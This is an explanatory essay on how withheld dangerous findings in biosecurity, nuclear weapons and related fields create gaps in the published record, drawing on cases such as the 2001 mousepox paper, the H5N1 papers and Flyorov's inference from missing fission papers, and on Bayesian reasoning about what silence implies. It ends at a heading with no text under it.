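# Reasoning about risks one cannot see when dangerous findings are withheld

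## Which dangerous findings are withheld, and why?

People who work in biosecurity, which aims to prevent disease outbreaks that people cause by accident or on purpose, sometimes discover a new way to cause harm. They may keep it to themselves or tell only a few colleagues. Specialists in nuclear weapons, computer security and artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice. Withholding a dangerous method protects the public when it keeps the method from someone who would use it, but it also leaves gaps in the published literature. Readers who rely on that literature may underestimate some of a field's dangers. Specialists don't tell each other everything either, so there may be nobody who knows all the dangers.

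### Basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the subject's central term, *information hazard*, for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal virus creates such a risk, because a skilled person might use it to rebuild the virus. An idea can also create this risk without any technical details. After the first atomic bomb exploded, every government knew that such a bomb would work, and that knowledge alone made trying to build one more worthwhile.

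An *attention hazard* is an information hazard created by drawing attention to a danger, even when the facts are already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for a good one. If officials talk constantly about defence against viruses and hardly ever about explosives, the adversary learns to focus the search on viruses.

*Dual-use research* is research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) gives the example of a study of how a common drug works, which helps doctors but could also help someone alter a germ so that the drug fails. Much of biology is dual-use, so until 2026 US policy singled out a smaller class called "dual-use research of concern". *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra et al., 2025) defines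 this class as work that someone could use to cause serious harm with little or no modification.

How dangerous a fact is depends on who might use it. A *threat model* describes who could cause harm, how, and with what resources. The threat model for a nuclear weapon is limited to states with industrial plants, since nobody else could build one even with perfect knowledge. A flaw in a bank's software may be exploitable by one person with a computer.

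The *risk landscape* of a field is the set of all its dangers, known or unknown, with their likelihood and severity. In 1970, the risk landscape of infectious disease already included HIV, which no doctor had yet described. A *withheld finding* is a result or idea that its holder keeps private, or shares only with selected people, because it could be misused.

### Forms of withholding

A scientist can prevent a dangerous finding by not doing the work. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard of a plan at Stanford to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recount in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that he and a colleague drafted a letter of warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it. The concern spread anyway, and in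 1974 scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments of this kind. A conference at Asilomar in 1975 agreed that the work should go on under strict guidelines. Some experiments, however, may never be acceptable. In *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, Imperiale and Relman (2017) give the example of trying to make HIV spread through the air. They see no sign that the virus will evolve this ability on its own, and so see no benefit in creating such a virus first.

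Researchers can withhold a finding entirely by not writing it up. They give up career credit by doing this, since universities seldom award tenure for unpublished work, and outsiders have no way of noticing. A missing detail in a published paper is easier to notice. In 2013, the discoverers of what they took to be a new botulinum toxin published their papers without its genetic sequence and disclosed the omission.

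Then there is sharing within a small circle. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, a guide for newcomers to the field, expect that it will sometimes be right to tell a few people who could develop a countermeasure and nobody else. Cryptographers have a looser custom. Many of them send their papers to the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking agency, before publication, although nothing compels them to. The National Academies' *Information Restriction and Control Regimes* traces this habit to a quarrel in the 1980s, when the government tried to impose review and had to settle for asking. (The text is a chapter of a 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism, often called the Fink report after its chairman, Gerald Fink.)

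The last form is state classification, which makes disclosure a crime. Its reach in the United States is limited. A 1985 presidential directive allows no restriction on federally funded basic research short of formal classification, unless a statute provides for one, and officials can normally classify only work from government laboratories or government contracts. Nuclear weapons and patents are exceptions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an inventor to disclose a privately owned invention, and the maximum penalty for disobeying is two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to *Dangerous Minds* (Vanzant, 2010). A university biologist with an alarming result usually falls under neither exception. Officially, the choice is between open publication and a classification system that Imperiale and Relman consider impractical for open, multinational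 work. Researchers and editors have therefore had to improvise, and two influenza and poxvirus cases show how.

### Mousepox, 2001

Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Australia were looking for a way to control mouse populations. They added a gene that acts on the immune system to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed mice that had been vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox does not make people ill, but it is closely related to smallpox, which raised the worry that the same change might make smallpox resistant to its vaccine.

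According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers told their reviewers beforehand that a lethal virus might result, though they thought it unlikely, and two committees asked for only routine containment. After the experiment, they consulted Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, both authorities on smallpox, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The Australian government found no breach of the treaty against biological weapons and did not object either. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001.

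Lewis and colleagues report that the government preferred publication mainly because another group might otherwise cause an accident by putting a similar gene into a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Critics replied that information about how to strengthen a virus that kills 30% of those it infects is only a danger to society. A second Australian group, from the same institution, argued that the outcome was predictable and that nobody should have run the experiment. Others thought the researchers had helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

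Jackson pointed out that four earlier papers had already described viruses of this general kind becoming more lethal. If so, much of the danger was in print before 2001, which weakens the charge that his paper revealed a secret, but the attention hazard remains. *New Scientist* ran a story to coincide with the paper, newspapers took it up, and interest revived after someone posted anthrax spores to American targets that autumn. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, as conceding that telling scientists what their discoveries could do also brings the possibilities "to the attention of the unscrupulous". Alistair Ramsay, a member of the team, told *Physiology News* that publication would have been right even after the anthrax attacks, though he thought the balance of opinion might then have been against it.

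Publication also made the next disclosure easier. Mark Buller's group in St Louis made further altered mousepox viruses to test treatments. Buller answered critics in CIDRAP News' *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus* by saying that everything except the treatment was "already out there" from the Australian paper.

During the debate, people also told stories about other laboratories where researchers had got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing. Lewis and colleagues present these only as stories, with no names, number of cases or source, so they are weak evidence that such things happened and don't show how often. They are at least plausible, because a scientist in that position has every reason to leave no record, and if a group did destroy its stocks, the literature would look the same as it does now.

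### The H5N1 papers, 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is an avian influenza virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who works in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. The US government had paid for the work, and both groups were working to publish their papers in journals.

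The papers came before the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. In 2005 the board had quickly supported publication of work that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. This time, according to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014), it asked for publication to be halted and the details of the methods removed, fearing that somebody would use them to start a pandemic. The Dutch government also tried to use export controls. Influenza researchers stopped this type of work under a moratorium while governments and the World Health Organization conferred. By 30 March 2012 the board had reversed its position, and both papers appeared that year.

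Opponents of the research said that the scientists were creating a new risk, and that anyone who had the sequences of the altered viruses would find it much easier to make a harmful strain. Supporters answered that such a virus might already be evolving in nature. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus occurred in wild bird strains, though never all in one strain, and health agencies that knew which mutations mattered could watch for them. Supporters could also point to how deadly bird flu can be in people. Lewis and colleagues count 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases and 454 deaths since 2003, a fatality rate of about 53% (they print 58%), compared with 2.5% in the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 50 million people. The rate among confirmed cases probably overstates the true one, since mild infections can easily go untested, but even a much lower rate would be terrible in a virus that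 spread like seasonal flu.

Both sides could accept those figures and still disagree, because the same figures that alarm people worried about misuse also give people worried about evolution more reason to monitor the virus. They disagree about whether surveillance teams and vaccine makers could do more with the list of mutations than an attacker could. Lewis and colleagues regard that question as largely unresolved.

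No one proposed restrictions until a conference audience had heard about the results and two journals had become involved. Imperiale and Relman quote the board's 2016 conclusion that it is hard to limit access to findings once a study is complete. A late attempt to restrict them can also do harm, because a public dispute over publication shows would-be attackers which lines of work experts fear most.

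### Evidence that publicity matters

For a long time this last worry rested mostly on reasoning. The best-known evidence is a 1999 email to an associate from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, which *The Atlantic* printed in 2004. In the passage Bakerlee and Alexanian quote, he wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply". Lewis and colleagues add an older case, in which Japan inferred from the Geneva agreement against biological warfare that the Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them.

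The email is one man's account of how his organisation came to an idea. It supports the claim that alarm can start a weapons programme, but it provides little evidence about whether alarm can make one succeed. It also doesn't count directly against scientific papers, because al-Zawahiri was responding to talk of how easy the weapons were to make, and people can talk about that without a laboratory result.

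Bakerlee and Alexanian use invented numbers to illustrate the harm of early publicity. In their example, one weapon design accounts for 5% of the catastrophic biological risk of the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years whatever anyone does, so the world is exposed to it for 20 years. If someone publicises the design today, the exposure lasts 30 years. If risk grows in proportion to exposure, the design's share then rises from 5% to 7.5% of the original total. This calculation leaves out anything that defenders might achieve with ten years' warning. It would be about right for a weakness that they could never repair, but wrong for one that they could repair in two years.

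### The case for openness

The 2004 Fink report took up an argument for openness that a panel led by Dale Corson had made in 1982. Scientists who communicate freely can check each other's results, build on them and avoid repeating work. Corson's panel thought that a country gets more security from the achievements that openness makes possible than from secrecy. Lewis and colleagues also argue that secrecy can make accidents and attacks more dangerous, because people who don't know about a dangerous experiment may repeat it by accident, and defenders cannot prepare for threats they have not heard of.

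The National Academies also gave reasons to doubt that the controls on nuclear physics and cryptography would work in biology. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, so a state can guard the material even after the principles are common knowledge. Biology has no comparable material to guard, and the same basic science serves medicine and weapons. Biology is also a much larger field. The main cryptography journal published about 20 papers a year at that time, while the American Society for Microbiology alone published 6,000.

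The report therefore rejected government review of papers and recommended that scientists and journals police themselves. Vanzant objects that a voluntary system cannot stop a single author who disagrees from publishing anyway, a problem that grows as more people are able to act alone. He adds that the government may know more than any editor about what terrorists are looking for. Both points are fair, but a censor would have to read many papers to find the few dangerous ones.

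### Other reasons for silence

People also withhold information for reasons unrelated to misuse. Firms protect what they know from competitors with non-disclosure agreements, physical security and pay that discourages staff from leaving. Bostrom observes that serious academics may avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, in which case the gap in the literature reflects embarrassment and may not hide any finding. States have diplomatic and strategic reasons. Bostrom suggests that the Cold War superpowers may have kept their intentions ambiguous because a threat that leaves something to chance can deter when a definite one would not be believable.

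These motives mix easily with real concern, and saying that publication would be dangerous is more respectable than admitting a wish to stay ahead. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a finding is being withheld for safety or for advantage. After other laboratories examined the botulinum strain of 2013, a commentary that Lewis and colleagues quote warned scientists against impeding their competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons.

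### The position in 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. Research that might turn out to fit this definition needs a review by an independent body first. Galen Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy applies based on the possible consequences of the research. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write their own guidance.

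The policy relies mainly on preventing dangerous findings and much less on hiding them. Agencies can attach precautions about information to a grant, but beyond that journals need only "consider" stricter review. A federally funded scientist who unexpectedly gets a result in the forbidden class must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions that take no federal money are only strongly encouraged to do the same. The review body will publish a yearly report that omits anything that would compromise national security, laboratory safety, personal privacy or business secrets. Readers who notice a gap in the report may not learn which of these reasons explains it.

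The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private research. The National Academies found in 2004 that most scientists accepted this. In computer security, someone who finds a software flaw can tell the maker and publish after it is fixed, but Bakerlee and Alexanian note that such fixes are vastly harder in biology.

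AI developers can withhold a model or one of its abilities, as well as a written result. The boundaries are still unsettled where AI meets biology. Bakerlee and Alexanian are comfortable with newcomers discussing published tests of what information users can get from language models, the systems behind chatbots, about familiar agents such as anthrax. They are warier of anything that bears on a model's ability to generate ideas for new weapons. The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Atanda and colleagues at the research organisation RAND wrote their own procedure for deciding what to publish, partly because the federal rules in force in 2025 did not cover such work.

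## Why might nobody have the full picture?

A field's dangers can be published, privately known, or undiscovered. A privately known danger is one that at least one person has found but nobody has published. An undiscovered danger is one that nobody has found, usually because nobody has looked. A danger can move between these groups. For example, the lethality of the altered mousepox virus was undiscovered until the Australian experiment, privately known while the team took advice, and published in February 2001.

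Even a senior official with a security clearance may not know all the dangers that others have found and kept private. To compile a full list, the official would have to hear from university scientists, companies, other agencies and foreign governments, all of whom have reasons to keep quiet. The list would also leave out dangers nobody has discovered, though the official's experience might suggest where some of them are.

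### Sharing by trust

Outside government, people often share dangerous findings only with those they trust. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours talked to more than a dozen biosecurity experts and published 11 of their replies in *Anonymous answers*. Before telling anyone something sensitive, one expert asks whether the information is needed to prompt action, whether the listener has the power to act, and whether the listener can be discreet. These questions are sensible but much easier to answer about a friend than about a stranger, so a scientist abroad who has a related finding is unlikely to be told.

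A finding shared in this way also tends to stop with the person who receives it. Another expert often thought the secrets people passed on were not worth keeping, but kept them anyway to be cooperative and trustworthy. The same expert had more trouble with other people's secrecy than with handling sensitive information, and thought colleagues one or two levels down had it much worse. A third had struggled even to define the problem when entering the field, because nobody would spell it out. Eleven interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk about secrecy. Still, the complaint about being shut out came from someone senior, who would probably hear more than most.

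### Need-to-know rules

Under a government need-to-know rule, a person must show a reason for seeing a piece of information before getting it. The 9/11 Commission objected that this assumes someone can tell in advance who will need the information. In January 2000 the National Security Agency had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al-Hazmi, later one of the 9/11 hijackers, but had not distributed it. Other agencies could have obtained it only by asking, and none did, presumably because they didn't know it existed.

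The Commission also noted that officials risked criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing too much information, but none for sharing too little. Information got stuck inside agencies as well as between them. Salon (2004) quotes the Commission's staff as concluding that before the attacks the FBI "did not have an adequate ability to know what it knew".

Need-to-know rules can also hide a danger from the people closest to it. During the Second World War, the physicist Richard Feynman went from the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists were designing the atomic bomb, to the Oak Ridge plant, which produced uranium for it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he helped engineers there work out how to store material without setting off an accidental chain reaction. In his account, reproduced on the blog Chemjobber (2013), a lieutenant passed on a colonel's order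 that Feynman should tell the staff what to do but not how neutrons work, because the army wanted to "keep things separate". The army gave way after Feynman answered that people could not follow safety rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless he could explain.

Feynman believed that the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention to the problem. This is one participant's recollection, and he liked telling good stories. But the danger he describes is plausible, because the people who understood neutrons and the people who stored the uranium worked at different sites, and the army had a policy of keeping them from sharing what they knew.

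### The wall around classified work

The historian of science Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, tried to estimate how much writing the US government keeps secret. He concluded that the classified world is five to ten times larger than the open literature that reaches libraries. He compared the two in several ways:

| | Classified | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Pages added in a year (about 2001) | 250 million, after subtracting declassified pages | 60 million, in all of Harvard's libraries |
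| People | 4 million with a security clearance | 500,000 US college professors |
| Total pages | about 8 billion since 1978 | 7.5 billion in the Library of Congress |

Galison's comparison of people gives a ratio of eight to one, and his comparison of yearly growth gives a little over four to one, which he rounds up to five. The total page counts are about equal, so they don't support his headline figure, which depends on growth and staffing. He admits that nobody has a good idea of the real number and that well-informed people disagree by several orders of magnitude.

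Page counts are also a poor measure of dangerous findings. Of the 33 million classification decisions in 2001, only about 261,000 declared something secret for the first time. The rest covered new documents that drew on material already classified. Much of the protected material concerned subjects unrelated to dangerous science, such as military plans and codes. Galison's figures therefore don't show that there are five or ten hidden dangers for every published one.

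Galison's figures are better evidence that nobody inside the classified world can survey all of it. The National Research Council reported in 1995 that the Department of Energy, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, held about 280 million classified pages. The department's reviewers would have needed 9,000 years to go through them, even if no new pages were added. Galison adds that need-to-know rules keep officials who classify documents in different subjects from talking to each other, so each branch develops its own habits of secrecy.

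Secrecy keeps discoveries from open science. Satellites looking for secret nuclear tests detected gamma-ray bursts, which are among the most violent explosions in the universe. The findings became public, so astronomers could study the bursts, which became a major subject in astrophysics. When a finding is withheld because it is dangerous, the people who might notice its importance may never hear of it.

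The editorial *Secret Science* (2023) notes that few historians have security clearances and that those who do cannot freely publish what they learn. Alex Wellerstein, who wrote a history of American nuclear secrecy, decided to do without a clearance, and the fuller knowledge that came with it, so that he could publish. Anyone who wants to describe all the risks faces the same choice between publishing an incomplete account and having a fuller one they can't share.

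### Nobody to collect the findings

Many of these barriers would matter less if every finding eventually reached one office. The 9/11 Commission found that nobody was setting common standards for sharing information across the US government, and it proposed a National Intelligence Director with the power to set them. That proposal was about terrorism, and the government already employed thousands of people to collect intelligence. Bringing findings together would be harder in biosecurity, because many of the people who might find something dangerous don't work for a government.

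One expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours works in government and can pass critical information to people able to act on it, but thought that academics struggle to do the same. A government contractor who discovers a new weakness has a classification guide to follow. The expert wanted guidelines and safe channels for scientists who have none.

The reporting duty in the US policy of July 2026 provides part of the picture, but it covers only federally funded work, and each report goes to the agency that paid for that work. Even if every agency kept perfect records, someone would still have to compare them.

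### Not looking

Some researchers avoid looking for dangers. One of the interviewed experts does not deliberately try to think of everything bad that could happen, and regards doing so as outside the job. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe a similar attitude in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They report that non-experts are encouraged to stay away from biological risks, in case speculation about powerful weapons inspires terrorists or hostile states.

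A good argument for this restraint is that nobody can leak or steal a finding that nobody has made. Crawford and colleagues give the argument against it in a hypothetical example, in which defenders avoid thinking about a certain kind of attack while attackers think about it and build a weapon that the defenders could have prepared for.

Which argument is stronger depends on who would have the idea first. Crawford and colleagues think that biosecurity researchers are often better educated or more creative than the people who would misuse their ideas, and that there are probably more of them. If so, a defender who looks for new weapons is likely to think of things that a terrorist group would have missed. A state weapons programme with trained scientists, however, may find the same things without help. Restraint therefore protects more against terrorists than against states, and in both cases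 the defenders don't discover the danger.

Listing the subjects that researchers avoid or have stopped discussing could help map the gaps, but the list would itself be an attention hazard. Even asking in public why nobody has written about a subject may prompt someone to investigate it. Similarly, Galison explains that US officials may classify the fact that the government is interested in a particular project.

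People who notice a gap also have a reason to keep it to themselves. Crawford and colleagues complain that someone can end a discussion by calling it an information hazard and then decline to explain why, because the explanation might also be hazardous. The caution may be justified, but nobody else can check whether it is, and two people who have noticed different gaps may never discuss them.

### Facts that nobody puts together

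The barriers so far keep people from learning what someone else already knows. They can also keep a danger undiscovered when the facts that would reveal it are already known but spread among different people. Logicians who study knowledge call this *distributed knowledge*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) defines as what a group would know if its members shared everything they individually know. A single member may or may not already know all of it.

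In the simplest case, one person knows that if A is true then B is true, and another knows that A is true. Neither knows B, but together they could work it out. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) uses this example and compares 12 definitions of distributed knowledge, which differ in, for example, how the members of a group share information and whether all of them or only one must learn the result. Under all of them, it is enough that the members could share what they know, even if they never do. When findings are withheld, the members may have promised not to share them.

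The screening of DNA orders has this structure. Companies make DNA to order, and their screeners check whether a customer could use it to cause harm. One of the experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours said that screeners can ask the government for help but that it tells them only some of the sequences it believes to be dangerous. Suppose that a customer orders one of two sequences, S or T, and that exactly one of them is dangerous. That leaves four possibilities:

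| | S is dangerous | T is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Customer ordered S | harmful order | harmless order |
| Customer ordered T | harmless order | harmful order |

The screener sees that the customer ordered S, which rules out the bottom row, but cannot tell which column is correct. A government official knows that S is the dangerous one, which rules out the right-hand column, but has not seen the order. Each is left with one harmful possibility and one harmless one. If they combined what they know, only the top left cell would remain, and they would know the order was harmful. Logicians define a group's distributed knowledge the same way, by keeping only the possibilities that no member can rule out.

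The expert said this treatment of screeners is probably the strongest argument against withholding information, because it treats the people who guard the step from digital sequence to physical DNA as untrusted outsiders. The complaint comes from one anonymous person, and the 80,000 Hours article doesn't corroborate it. The government probably worries that a complete list of dangerous sequences would be valuable to an attacker, and that every company with a copy would be another place to steal it from. Cryptographic screening, which checks orders against a list the screener cannot read, might remove the need to choose between sharing the list and protecting it. But if the expert is right, a screener may currently approve an order that somebody in government would have stopped.

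Crawford and colleagues worry about a similar problem in laboratories that sell their services piecemeal. A customer could split a project into steps that look harmless separately, and no worker would see enough of it to object. Secrecy can also mean hiding only a connection. Galison describes how the US government gradually released information about one method of enriching uranium. By 1952 people could discuss the physics, the chemistry and even the engineering designs of single units, as long as they did not identify them as parts of the Oak Ridge plant.

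### How many combinations one person can see

An example with invented numbers shows how easily researchers can miss combinations of findings. Suppose a field has 200 researchers and 100 withheld findings, and each finding reaches 10 researchers. The average researcher then knows 5 of the 100 findings, and a well-connected one might know 20.

Some dangers may appear only when someone puts two findings together. A hundred findings make 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. The well-connected researcher, who knows 20 of them, can see 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, or about 4%. For dangers that require three findings, the share of combinations the researcher can see falls to 0.7%.

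Most pairs would be harmless. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly, this researcher would miss about 96% of them. The true share might be lower, because findings that combine are likely to come from neighbouring subjects, and people in neighbouring subjects are more likely to talk to each other. It might also be higher, because the calculation assumes that anyone who knows two findings will notice what they imply together. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka pointed out in 1962 that people often know something without seeing what follows from it, especially when it is complicated.

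As a group, the researchers might still see all 4,950 pairs of findings. If each of the 200 people knew exactly 5 findings, each would see 10 pairs, and together they would see at most 2,000. At least 2,950 pairs, or about 60%, would go unseen. But if the same 10 people heard all 100 findings and the rest heard none, the average would still be 5, and each of those 10 would see every pair. The amount of sharing is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the findings keep reaching the same people.

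### Do the experts cover the field between them?

Some people who favour discretion believe that biosecurity is close to the second case. They think the people who matter are few and mostly known, so a scientist with an alarming result can contact them directly. Gregory Lewis, the lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, defended part of this view in his comments on the post by Crawford and colleagues. He thought that the existing community covers the field "fairly competently", and he disputed the claim that fear of information hazards was suppressing much valuable discussion. He wrote that people are often discreet for other reasons, such as political sensitivity.

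Lewis's main example was disease surveillance. Someone worried about a global catastrophe wants much the same surveillance system as someone worried about ordinary outbreaks, and governments already spend billions of dollars and employ many able professionals to deal with ordinary outbreaks. A commenter called Spiracular doubted that a mature bureaucracy is evidence of competence. As a test, Spiracular asked whether Lewis and his colleagues usually found that someone had already tried their good, practical ideas. Lewis replied that this was somewhat true. In a fair number of cases, he had found his idea in the literature or colleagues had told him that people were already working on it. Where obvious improvements had not happened, he mostly blamed the difficulty of winning support for them and carrying them out.

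Lewis's experience is good evidence about surveillance, where he could look up what others had done. He couldn't check for withheld findings this way, because if he searched for a dangerous idea and found nothing, either nobody had thought of it or someone had and kept quiet. His experience therefore supports the view that experts have thought hard about defences, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone has collected the privately known dangers.

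The two halves of the argument are also in tension. A field with billions of dollars and many able professionals may well be competent, but its members are less likely to know each other and exchange secrets. Lewis had three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, yet considered himself well below average in experience at most expert meetings he attended. That suggests the field has a lot of expertise but is too large for everyone in it to confide in everyone else.

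A small group inside one government could hear about nearly every dangerous finding, and its members would have no reason to give anonymous interviews about it. Complaints from senior people who feel shut out don't disprove this, but they do suggest that seniority isn't enough to get in, which matters when deciding how far to defer to an insider. The group would still depend on reports from university scientists, who have no obvious place to send them, and from companies and foreign governments, which don't want to share what they know.

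## What does silence tell you?

A reader who searches the literature and finds no report of a danger may conclude that the danger isn't real, because somebody would have reported it. Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, named an essay after this reasoning, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In an Illinois Times column, he calls it the "no news shortcut" and says that it often works. Someone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can assume that it is still standing. But a friend of Goldberg's used the same reasoning to deny that extreme poverty had fallen greatly over two decades. It had fallen, but the decline had received little news coverage.

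### When no news is good news

The philosophy paper *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* sets out the conditions that Goldberg thinks this reasoning must meet to give knowledge. Some source must tend to report on the subject, reliably uncover and publish the facts, and have had enough time to do so. The person must have heard nothing, and must be someone whom a report would have reached.

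The paper compares two people who rely on newspapers. A woman in Manhattan overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses the story because the papers would have reported it, and she is right. A white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s overhears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. He dismisses the story for the same reason, but it is true, and his newspaper was always unlikely to report it. He can't notice the mistake from the newspaper alone, because it looks the same whether the reporters found nothing or never looked.

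Someone who searches the biology literature for dangers is often in the Detroit worker's position. A danger missing from the literature may be undiscovered or known privately, and publication may come years late. Chemists in California identified plutonium in 1941, but *Physical Review* printed the papers on its discovery only after the war. APS News (2024) could not establish whether the editor, John Tate, telephoned to check that publication was safe or trusted his own judgement. A physicist who concluded in 1944 that nobody had made the element, because no paper described it, would have been wrong.

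Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) argue in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence if the source covers its subject well enough. They agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that the news must also travel beyond whoever first learns it. A foreign story may pass from a local reporter to a global news agency and then to a national one before anyone reads it. A dangerous finding may have to pass from a student to a supervisor, a reviewer and an editor, and any of them can stop it.

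### Putting a number on silence

Coverage is a matter of degree, so it helps to calculate how much a given silence should change someone's mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, does this:

P(danger | silence) = P(silence | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(silence)

The vertical bar means "given". P(danger), the prior, is the probability of danger before taking the silence into account. P(silence) is the overall chance of silence, summed over the cases with and without a danger.

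Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts suspect 1,000 dangers, each with a 20% chance of being real and serious. About 200 would then be real and serious, and 800 would not. The table shows how a reader should judge a suspicion that nobody has confirmed in print, in an open field and in a secretive one.

| | Open field: 90% of real dangers reach print | Secretive field: 10% of real dangers reach print |
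|---|---|---|
| Real dangers, unpublished | 20 | 180 |
| Unfounded suspicions, so nothing to publish | 800 | 800 |
| Chance that an unconfirmed suspicion is real | 20 ÷ 820 = about 2% | 180 ÷ 980 = about 18% |

Silence is almost conclusive evidence against a danger in a field where researchers openly report the dangers they find, but it is very little evidence in a field where they usually withhold them. If people withhold severe findings more often than mild ones, silence is weakest as evidence against the worst dangers.

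A reader hears of a real danger only if researchers discover it, they publish it, and the reader comes across what they published. If researchers discover half of all real dangers and publish 60% of those, and the reader comes across 90% of what they publish, the reader hears of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27% of them. Silence then lowers the probability that a danger exists from 20% to about 15%. A reader who considers only the 60% publication rate would get 9%, which is too reassuring.

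A long silence is stronger evidence against a danger than a short one, up to a point. If each real danger has a 10% chance of being published in any year, then after ten years of silence the probability that the danger exists falls to 8%. But if researchers will never publish half of the real dangers, the probability cannot fall below 11%, because more years of silence only rule out the dangers that somebody would eventually have published.

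### Why ordinary silence never raises the probability

In all these examples silence lowers the probability of danger, if only slightly. Even in a secretive field, the lack of reports isn't a sign that something is wrong. By Bayes' rule, evidence raises the probability of a danger only if it is more likely when the danger exists than when it doesn't. Silence is certain when there is no danger, because nobody has anything to report, so it can't be more likely when there is one.

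The economist Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a piece of news *neutral* if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so that it leaves every prior unchanged. If people withheld every dangerous finding, the lack of reports would be neutral, giving neither reassurance nor cause for alarm. A reader in such a field should keep the 20%.

People sometimes report dangers that don't exist, so silence isn't certain even when there is no danger. In a field where experts hid nearly all the real dangers while amateurs speculated freely about imaginary ones, a lack of reports could even be evidence of danger, though the effect would be tiny. If 2% of real dangers and 5% of imaginary ones got into print, silence would raise the probability of a real danger from 20% to about 20.5%.

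### Conspicuous silence

Silence can be alarming when people stop publishing work they would normally have continued to publish. Suppose a line of research has a 30% chance of going quiet if it has led to a serious danger, and a 5% chance if it hasn't, because grants run out and scientists change subjects. Of 1,000 lines of research with the same 20% prior, 60 of the 200 dangerous ones go quiet, and so do 40 of the 800 harmless ones. A line that has gone quiet therefore has a 60 ÷ 100 = 60% chance of being dangerous. For lines still being published, the chance falls slightly, to about 16%.

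The result depends heavily on how often harmless research stops. If the rate is 15% rather than 5%, 120 harmless lines go quiet and the probability falls to 33%. An outsider who doesn't know the field well can easily misjudge this rate. Even with the original numbers, someone who checks all 1,000 lines for suspicious gaps will find 40 gaps in harmless research.

The best-known case is that of Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he searched foreign journals in 1942 for work on nuclear fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a fission bomb, and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme.

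Flyorov knew enough to judge how much physicists would normally publish on fission. They had strong reasons to pursue it after its discovery was announced in 1939, so loss of interest could not easily explain why the papers stopped completely. The war was a better innocent explanation because it took scientists away from their laboratories, but it would have reduced work in every branch of physics. Flyorov noticed that one subject, fission, had vanished from journals that were still coming out.

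Flyorov was right that the Western Allies were building a bomb. Germany also had a uranium project, but its scientists never came close to a weapon. Conspicuous silence is evidence that people think a subject is sensitive, and they may think so long before they know whether anything will come of it. The secrecy still protected something, because Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a project existed, but not how to make plutonium.

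His letter may also have mattered less than the story suggests. Linda Hall Library says Stalin promptly set up a programme in response. A short Russian profile, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, says the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. On that account, the missing papers made Flyorov suspicious, but the Soviet government had better evidence by the time it recalled him.

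### When silence counts as a confession

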